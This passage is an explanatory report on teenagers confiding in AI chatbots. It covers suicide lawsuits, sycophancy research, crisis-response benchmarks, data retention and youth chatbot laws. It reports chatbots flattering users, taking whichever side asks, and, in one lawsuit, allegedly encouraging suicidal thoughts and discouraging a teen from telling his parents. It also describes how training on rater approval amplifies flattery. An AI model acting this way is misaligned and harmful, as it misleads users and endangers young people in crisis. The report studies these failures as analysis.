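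Researchers would struggle to justify giving a chatbot to distressed teenagers who had never used one to see whether they got worse. A safer trial would recruit teenagers who already confide in a chatbot, ask a random half to stop for a month, offer everyone a human counsellor, and compare the two groups' moods and friendships at the end. Those asked to stop might keep using the chatbot, or might miss it badly at first, so researchers would need to keep measuring for some time after the month ended.

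### Deaths and lawsuits

The greatest fear about confiding in chatbots is that a young person in crisis will tell nobody else. Several families say this happened to their child.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. His mother sued Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to one of them and increasingly isolated, and that the company had marketed a dangerous and untested product without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026, Character.AI and its founders settled this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

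Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for about seven months. In a lawsuit against OpenAI that August, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him information about methods and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. But it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Other families have since sued OpenAI, including the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026.

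A court that allows a case to proceed has decided only that the claims deserve a hearing, and a settlement doesn't determine whether a chatbot caused harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid the publicity of a trial.

Since November 2025, Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, a few months later, software that estimates whether a user is a minor and, if so, applies extra protections. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. Some young people want chatbots to do more to connect users with human help. At JED's briefing for Congress in July 2026, Hanae Noirbent of its youth council said AI could direct people to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the US can call or text.

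Character.AI's ban also gave researchers a way to study how losing a chatbot companion affects loneliness. Thousands of teenagers presumably lost one at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to their own lives. If their loneliness then changed in a way that other teenagers' didn't, the ban would be a likely cause.

### What a single case can show

A conversation log can show how a safeguard failed. If a chatbot gave a boy a helpline number in the first week but had stopped by the sixth month, engineers know what to fix and don't need a second case to justify fixing it. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm.

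Individual cases are a poor guide to how common the harm is. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in a country die by suicide in one year, and 64% of teenagers there use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 640 of those who died would have used one, and some would have written to it about how they felt. Finding such conversations on a teenager's phone therefore doesn't by itself show that they contributed to the death.

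But a real danger could easily go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, if chatbots raised the risk among users by a tenth, there would be about 64 more deaths, and no one could reliably tell from the logs which deaths were those 64 and which were the other 640.

The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative, because parents sue when they find disturbing messages and newspapers print the worst of them. If a chatbot persuades a girl to wake her mother one night, no court record will show it, and her mother may never learn that the chatbot suggested it.

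Investigators could estimate the risk by comparing the chatbot use of teenagers who died with that of teenagers of the same age and sex who had similar histories of depression but survived. They would need access to both groups' conversations and the consent of families and survivors. Only the companies hold the complete records.

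## How reliable are the answers and advice that chatbots give young people?

On factual questions, a teenager is usually right to believe a chatbot over whoever is nearby. Advice about a quarrel is less reliable, because the chatbot is given only one side and tends to favour the user. In a crisis, general-purpose chatbots have mostly responded sensibly to clear statements of danger, but they often miss hints, and AI companions have done much worse.

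### Checking a fact

In England, 47% of young people trust AI over a human to check a fact. Whether they are making a mistake depends on how often each is right. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of true-or-false questions right in some subject, a girl's father gets 75% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 28% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in 86% of those disagreements, so she should believe the chatbot when they disagree. It is still worth asking her father, because when the two agree they are right 98% of the time. If the subject is chemistry and her father is a chemist who gets 99% right, she should believe him instead.

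The best-known measurement of chatbot errors is out of date because the companies have since replaced the models it tested. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, often with the sources. That figure was never a good guide to homework answers either, because the news changes every day, while homework often covers settled facts such as the date of the Norman Conquest.

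In a more recent experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30, and randomly chose who could talk to a chatbot first. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a real but small gain that would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The tasks were problems on topics such as probability, which are much harder for a chatbot than looking up a fact, and participants may have ignored some correct answers.

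The chatbot also made them more confident, even on tasks that had no correct answer. So feeling more confident after talking to a chatbot is poor evidence of being right.

The way someone asks a question also affects the answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reviews one study in which models dropped their first answer for the user's in 58% of cases, and another in which they went along with users' false claims about 64% of the time. These rates come from older models and may have fallen since. Still, it is easy to ask "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" instead of "The Berlin Wall fell in 1991, didn't it?", which gives the chatbot a false date to agree with. If a chatbot agrees with a young person only after they argue with it, its agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

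### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it. After a model has learned to write fluently, the company developing it asks people to pick the better of two replies, many times over. It uses their choices to train a second model to predict which replies people will like, then adjusts the first model to produce replies that the second scores highly.

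Suppose that, when two replies are equally good, raters pick the more agreeable one 55% of the time. The second model learns to score agreeable replies slightly higher. Because the company has adjusted the chatbot to score as highly as possible, it may then give the more agreeable reply almost every time, far more often than the raters chose it.

People seem to prefer chatbots that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that challenged them. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers point out that a company that reduces flattery may therefore lose users.

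When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic than usual, though, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Existing chatbots may already be about as flattering as people want.

The trend in sycophancy is also less alarming than early research suggested. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise over time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that researchers first found larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, which implied that the problem would grow as models did.

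### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of their research in *Science* under the same title. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

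In an example from The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

On more general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time, if "48% higher" means 48 percentage points, as the labels on the researchers' chart suggest. But the human replies came from professional columnists and strangers on the internet. A teenager who didn't ask a chatbot would often ask a close friend, who might well be as quick to take her side.

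Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those given the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those given the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were roughly two to three times as large.

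The 10% is about half a point on a seven-point scale. It measures people's stated intentions straight after the conversation, and some of them may have apologised later anyway.

The effect may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. It was no different when the chatbot sounded warm or machine-like. Telling participants that a human had written the reply didn't change it either, so a flattering friend could presumably do the same damage. The effect was stronger among participants who thought their adviser was objective, which is a concern because some of the young people Hopelab interviewed went to AI for a neutral view of a quarrel.

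These experiments compared two chatbots with each other, but not with using no chatbot. A boy who spent the evening brooding instead of talking to a chatbot might have been just as unwilling to apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people without a chatbot, and their result was more encouraging. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the choice a participant was leaning towards than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they would have without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. Participants seem to have learned from the arguments against their view and discounted some of the flattery. Those who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than the rest.

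I would be cautious about applying this to quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were making decisions such as how to invest or whether to share money with a stranger, and the chatbot could point out considerations they had missed. In a quarrel, a teenager has often missed something the other person knows, which the chatbot has no way to find out.

### Are newer models any better?

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported some improvement. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

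Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which people pushed back in similar ways. In relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the version before it. Anthropic deliberately made that test hard by starting each conversation with an earlier model already flattering the user. However, another Claude model graded the test, and Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things changed too.

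The 25% also isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%. Anthropic looked at everyday conversations, many of them presumably with people who had done nothing wrong, while every poster in the Reddit set had been judged at fault.

Klem and Peters tested four models released since Cheng and colleagues' study, using posts from the same forum. They sent each post through both the website that ordinary users see and the API, which lets programmers send messages to a model directly. On the website, 82% of ChatGPT's results were sycophantic, compared with 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was slightly less sycophantic on its website. Teenagers use the websites and apps, but nearly all researchers test sycophancy through the API, so published rates may often be too low.

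But these percentages count some things that many people would call good manners, such as softening a criticism or acknowledging how the user feels. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite blunt human replies to show more understanding of the poster's view. The rewritten replies kept the original verdict in 98% of cases, yet scored as much more sycophantic. By these measures, a chatbot that writes "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" could score as more sycophantic than one that writes only "You were wrong."

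Isley and colleagues also found that readers thought the gentler wording made for better advice. The 200 participants rated human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after a model rewrote them, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen. Wording advice is one task on which AI can improve on human helpers, though a person had made the judgment in these replies.

One of Klem and Peters' tests avoids the problem of tone. They described each dispute twice, once from each side, and asked for a verdict with no explanation. If a model told both people that they weren't at fault, it was favouring whoever asked. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek did it for 43% of disputes on its website and 82% through the API. In one example, a 15-year-old was angry that her mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. The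 verdict was that the daughter wasn't at fault when the dispute was described from her side, and that the mother wasn't at fault when it was described from hers.

### One quarrel, three advisers

Suppose Maya, who is 15, tells a classmate that her friend Leah failed a maths exam. By lunchtime half the year knows, and Leah tells Maya not to come to her birthday party. Maya asks her friend Priya, her father and a chatbot whether she did anything wrong.

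| | What they know | What they don't know | What they are inclined to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Both girls, and that Leah had asked everyone to keep the result secret | That Maya lost another friend over gossip two years ago | Leah is overreacting |
| Her father | What happened two years ago | What anyone said at school this week | Say sorry, and it will blow over |
| The chatbot | What Maya types, and a great deal about how people fall out and make up | Anything Maya leaves out | Maya's feelings make sense, and here are some things she could try |

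Maya types that she told only one person and that Leah cancelled her invitation in front of everyone. She doesn't mention that the result was a secret. A frank adviser with only this account might also conclude that Leah had gone too far. So the chatbot can give bad advice without being sycophantic, and training it to flatter less wouldn't help.

Asking questions would help. Her father would probably ask what she had promised Leah. Chatbots can ask too, but they often don't. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers worried about their eating, weight or appearance. The two chatbots they tested gave lists of advice without asking for more information.

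If Leah asks the same chatbot that evening, it may well tell her that she is right to feel betrayed. Both girls would then go to school the next day more certain that they were right.

Maya could get a better answer by describing the quarrel as one between two people she doesn't know, or by telling it as Leah would. Klem and Peters cite research in which sycophancy varied with whether a statement began "I believe" or "They believe". She should also be wary if the chatbot changes its answer after she argues with it, given what Anthropic found about pushback.

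Which of the three is the best adviser depends on what Maya needs help with. Only Priya can tell her how upset Leah is, and her father is the most likely to notice that this has happened before. If Maya decides to apologise, the chatbot may be the best at helping her write the message.

### Teenagers in crisis

Researchers usually test how chatbots handle a crisis by posing as teenagers, since it would be wrong to study a real teenager in danger without stepping in. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots. One researcher played a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians then graded the conversations without knowing which chatbot each one came from.

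| | General assistants (30 conversations) | AI companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |

A parent who learns that a child confides in "AI" should therefore find out which kind. The study dates from the first half of 2025, before Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s, so the companions teenagers can use now may be different.

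*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, reports that general assistants respond significantly better than earlier versions did when a simulated young person says outright that they want to die. But it also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful content 44% of the time.

Chatbots still have trouble with hints. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current chatbots in more than 32,000 conversations. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, one AI model played the teenager, and another graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and instructed it to put safety first.

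The instruction sharply reduced some kinds of failure. For example, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, with or without the instruction. Even with it, they wrongly offered a mental health diagnosis in 60% of the cases where the issue came up.

Mock and colleagues ran several versions of each scenario, in which the teenager behaved differently, and counted a failure if the chatbot failed in any of them, so these rates are not the chance that any one conversation goes wrong. Without the instruction, the failure rate was only 20% when the teenager accepted help and 24% when the teenager declined it. Some of the failures are also debatable, since the clinicians who helped check the grading often disagreed with one another.

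The same data give some idea of whether newer versions are safer. Adding up the researchers' counts for each model gives these failure rates:

| Model | Reasoning before replying | No added instruction | Told the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium | 61% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 62% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 61% | 31% |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 52% | 22% |
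| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 43% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Maximum | 14% | 10% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Minimal | 40% | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Extra high | 29% | 8% |

Newer versions mostly did better, but they were often set to reason for longer before replying. The last two rows show the same model at different reasoning settings. More reasoning cut its failures by more than a quarter without the instruction and by about half with it. Teenagers on free plans may get less reasoning and so a less safe chatbot. Results also differed more between companies than between versions from the same company.

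Mock and colleagues tested models through the API, without the protections that companies add to their apps. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers the app itself. OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, and the institute's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections held up, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT still failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have.

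*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria that clinicians had approved for each conversation. The median model met 71% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. Scores were almost the same for under-18s and adults. Even when a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards getting help 35% of the time. But in 94.5% of a sample of those incomplete conversations, the model still offered some route to human help.

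Replies that clinicians had written or revised met 98.7% of the criteria, but the clinicians could see the criteria and the models couldn't, so this doesn't show that people do better than chatbots. A 15-year-old replying to a worrying message from a friend would probably score far lower than a clinician, and perhaps lower than most of the models.

That 15-year-old, however, can break a promise and wake an adult, which a chatbot can't do. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply, and found cases where it identified a risk but gave a reason to skip or delay a step. The reason was almost always that the teenager had already refused help. Alerts to parents are meant to cover this situation, but they didn't work reliably in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more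 than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. The only alerts came from accounts that already had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

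## Who can see what a young person tells a chatbot, and what does the law require?

A teenager's classmates will rarely learn what he tells a chatbot. But the company that runs it stores the conversation, and its staff, a court or occasionally his parents may find out what he said. American federal law protects children under 13 but has no special rules for older teenagers' chats. Some states have passed their own laws, though the strictest don't take effect until 2027.

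### From the phone to the courtroom

Suppose a 15-year-old in California tells ChatGPT that he is gay and that his parents would throw him out if they knew. ChatGPT can't encrypt his message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, as messaging apps such as Signal do, because OpenAI's computers need the text to produce an answer. OpenAI keeps the conversation in his account until he deletes it, and ChatGPT may save details as "memories" for later chats. At this point, his secret is most likely to get out through his own phone, since anyone who picks it up unlocked can scroll through his history.

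OpenAI may also use the conversation to train future models. Personal accounts allow this by default, but he can switch it off under "Data controls", according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. Training is unlikely to expose his words to a stranger, because models mostly reproduce passages that appeared many times in their training data. But once a model has been trained on his message, nobody can cleanly remove its influence, according to Terms.Law, a website that published an automated reading of OpenAI's policy.

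Software scans conversations for signs of danger, and staff may review what it flags, but they couldn't read everything. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The boy's message about his parents would probably attract no attention, but a message about killing himself might. American companies must report any sexual images of children they find, which can include pictures a teenager took of himself.

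Courts can order a chatbot company to keep users' conversations and hand them over. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new chats until that September. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Even without names, a message that mentions a school, a teacher and a swimming club may still identify the young person who wrote it.

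*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) compares conversations with a chatbot to talking to a doctor or a lawyer, and argues that they need the same level of protection. American law doesn't give them that protection, so Werdmuller is largely right to warn that these chats only feel private, although most of the people who might read them are strangers to the teenager.

### When a parent gets an alert

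As ConductAtlas (2026) recorded it in July, OpenAI's policy excludes children under 13 and requires a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can control certain settings and receive safety alerts. They can also set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI balances teen safety, privacy and age prediction in AI*, a news summary of the company's plans from September 2025. If the software can't determine whether a user is an adult, it applies the teenage version.

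Parents with linked accounts can't read the chats. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said that reviewers would check possible signs of acute distress before alerting a parent, and would share only what the parent needed to keep the child safe. Altman also wrote that the company would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents of a suicidal teenager in imminent danger.

Alerts are hard to get right because so few users are in danger at any one time. If 15 of 10,000 teenagers are planning to harm themselves, software that catches 12 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others sends reviewers about 62 cases, of which 50 are false alarms. If the reviewers then dismiss 40 of the false alarms and two of the real cases, 20 families get a warning, and ten of them don't need it.

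Most parents would probably accept that. But an unnecessary alert could seriously harm the boy in California, because his parents would ask what he had been writing about. He might also stop confiding in ChatGPT, or open an unlinked account. Missed cases may be the larger problem for now, since the alerts were unreliable in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

### Deleted and temporary chats

Deleting a chat removes it from the history at once, but the company may keep a copy for longer. A temporary chat never enters the history. The rules differ between companies:

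| | ChatGPT (2026) | Google's Gemini (late 2025) | Anthropic's Claude (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission | 13, or younger with an account a parent manages | 18 |
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user switches it off | On by default for adults, off by default for under-18s | If the user allows it |
| After the user deletes a chat | Usually gone within 30 days | Gone from the account, but Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years | Usually gone within 30 days |
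| Temporary chats | Kept for up to 30 days | Kept for up to 72 hours | Kept for about 30 days |

All three companies make exceptions for safety or legal reasons. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if they broke its rules. Google advised people in its notice not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

For the boy in California, a temporary chat would be a good way to hide a conversation from a brother who borrows his phone. OpenAI says it keeps temporary chats out of memory and training. But the company would still have the text for a few weeks, or longer if a court ordered it to keep it.

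These settings are worth rechecking because the rules change often. ConductAtlas' *Post-Deletion Data Retention* lists 24 changes to OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period. Companies can also find new uses for the kinds of data they already collect. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see, though not in the EU or the UK.

### Would a person keep the secret better?

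Human listeners leak in different ways. This is roughly how they compare in the United States, though the details vary by state:

| Listener | Whom they may tell | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| Parent | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| Doctor | Usually the parents, and others if there is a serious and imminent threat | Must report suspected child abuse. Teenagers can get some kinds of care without their parents knowing |
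| School counsellor | Parents or school staff, if the student is in danger | Must report suspected child abuse. Some states limit what schools may keep from parents |
| Chatbot company | Staff, contractors and, in an emergency, linked parents or the authorities | Must report sexual images of children and obey valid court orders |

In Britain, a doctor can usually keep the confidence of someone under 16 who is mature enough to understand the decision at hand.

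A secret that matters mainly at school, such as a crush, is safer with a chatbot than with a friend. OpenAI's reviewers have no reason to tell a teenager's classmates, whereas his best friend might let it slip. Professionals are safer for anything that might end up in court. Since 1996, federal courts have refused to make psychotherapists reveal what patients told them in confidence, but a teenager has no equivalent protection for what he tells a chatbot. A friend can also be made to testify but will remember only the gist, while the company has a timestamped record of every word.

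A person can also use judgment about whom to tell. A counsellor who learned that the boy was in danger at home might call a sympathetic aunt instead of his parents. An automatic alert would go to whichever parent had linked the account.

### Rules in force in December 2026

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, including some general assistants as well as apps built for companionship. The first row below gives the law's main duties, as summarised in *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an official analysis of its successor.

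| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For known minors, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, reminders to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Operators of AI companions | A protocol for suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human |
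| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | Online services aimed at under-13s, or that know a user is under 13 | A parent's consent before collecting a child's data. Parents can see the data and have it deleted |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | A legal basis for using data, and rights to see and erase it. Where a company relies on consent, a parent must give it for children below an age between 13 and 16, depending on the country |
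| EU AI Act | Companies that provide or use AI systems in the EU | Telling people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. No exploiting a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| UK Children's Code | Online services that under-18s are likely to use | High privacy by default, and an obvious sign to the child whenever a parent is monitoring them |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services that search the web or let users share content, including some chatbots | Protecting children from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders |

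The American rules in the table do little to keep a 15-year-old's conversations private. SB 243 and the New York law mainly regulate what the chatbot says, and COPPA covers only children under 13. A teenager in Paris or Manchester has stronger rights over the same conversation, including the right to ask for a copy.

Italy's data protection authority used these powers in 2025 to fine the company behind Replika, an AI companion, €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to check users' ages. In the UK, the Online Safety Act doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that only talks to one user and doesn't search the web. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

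The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has so far mainly gathered information. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders are not accusations of lawbreaking, but the commission can act against a company that deceives its users, for example by promising to delete chats and then keeping them.

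### What changes in 2027

California's new law, SB 1119, covers privacy in much more detail. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. It bars companies from selling what they learn about a child under 18 from chats, or using it to target advertisements (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They may still show a running-shoe advertisement to a girl who has just asked about running shoes. They may use a child's personal information for only a few other purposes, including to "provide or maintain" the service. A company might argue that this includes training its models, so a court may have to decide.

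By default, a chatbot won't carry information from one conversation into the next, and a child will be able to chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or to hide how much they use it.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law requires less than that. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must notify a linked parent, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child. That would give the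 boy in California some protection if the company knows what his parents are like.

The law also requires a company to keep the relevant chats for at least three years if it has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Families may need the chats as evidence, but a teenager who recovers can't make the company erase them during that time.

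SB 1119 removes the 2025 law's duties towards known minors, and nothing in its text delays that change until the new duties start. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for the first half of 2027 companies may have no duty under state law to remind teenagers to take breaks. They would still need a suicide protocol.

New York's youth chatbot safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that it bans 12 kinds of unsafe feature for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The banned features include flattery, suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or opinions, and encouraging secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical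 or mental health. If companies apply that strictly, a chatbot will have no record that a girl mentioned her eating disorder last week. This would protect her privacy, but it might also make the chatbot slower to detect that she is getting worse.

By July, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, LaCasse reports. A teenager's protection therefore depends partly on where they live.

### Bills in Congress

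In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require parental controls for chatbots and add privacy protections for minors, while letting states pass stricter laws.

Senate committees have approved three bills about chatbots, which would change a teenager's privacy in quite different ways.

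- **The CHATBOT Act** would give parents more control. Companies would have to get a parent's consent before a minor opened an account, and would offer "family accounts" for oversight, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), written when the bill was introduced, promised tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" a teenager's use.
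- **The Youth AI Privacy Act** would mainly restrict companies. The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that millions of teenagers disclose intimate details to chatbots. As introduced, it would have stopped companies from using what minors type for anything except answering them and fixing safety problems, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Markey. The committee weakened the bill, and EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that families lost the right to sue under it.
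- **The GUARD Act** would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check ages. It passed its committee unanimously, and eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* reports that it includes criminal penalties, for example for companions that encourage self-harm.

The first two bills could conflict. Senator Ted Cruz argued in committee that parents should be able to let a chatbot keep a child's conversations for longer, because memory makes it more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children, and neither position lets the teenager decide how long conversations are kept.

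If parents could see everything, the boy in California could no longer safely tell the chatbot that he is gay. The share of students who feel freer with a chatbot than with people might then fall, even though people had become no easier to talk to.

Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of October, when New York's governor signed her state's law. The fight over state laws complicates their chances of passing. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that the Trump administration and the technology industry want Congress to override some state AI laws, and that any serious attempt would have to include protections for children. Such a deal could strengthen protection for teenagers in most states but weaken it in California.

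### The free-speech objection

Supporters of these laws point to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and to the slow response to social media. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, said the stakes were too high to make the same mistakes again, according to his office's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. Newsom said parents can't compete with the engineering behind these products. OpenAI also backed SB 1119, which suggests that at least one large company can accept the rules.

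TechFreedom, an American think tank, argues that many of the proposals violate the First Amendment. Its lawyer Corbin Barthold reasons that a chatbot's output is information, which the public has a constitutional right to receive. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning the government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Barthold thinks bans on AI companions for minors fail that test.

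Precedent gives him some support. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state couldn't show that the games caused harm. The evidence on chatbots has a similar weakness, since surveys can't show whether confiding in them makes teenagers unhappy. But chatbots, unlike video games, respond to a child who says he wants to die, and courts haven't settled whether their replies count as protected speech. In 2025, the Supreme Court also allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, so states can restrict minors' access to some speech.

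Part of the argument holds even if the chatbot's replies have no protection. The boy's messages are his own speech, and a complete ban would stop him from sending them to the chatbot. A rule against selling his messages leaves him free to write them, so it should be easier to defend. New York's ban on flattery is more open to challenge because it depends on what the chatbot says. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told LaCasse and the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published, that the law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

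Protecting minors can also reduce everyone's privacy, because a company can't treat teenagers differently without working out which users are teenagers. Roll Call reports that Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to rely on driving licences, passports, face scans or software that studies what users do. New York tries to limit the loss of privacy by requiring companies to offer an option that doesn't need government ID and to delete the age data afterwards. California lets companies avoid age checks if they give every user the protections meant for children.

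In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans and age verification. Parental controls suit families that get on well. Mullin (2026) objects to the CHATBOT Act on similar grounds in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

### What the public wants

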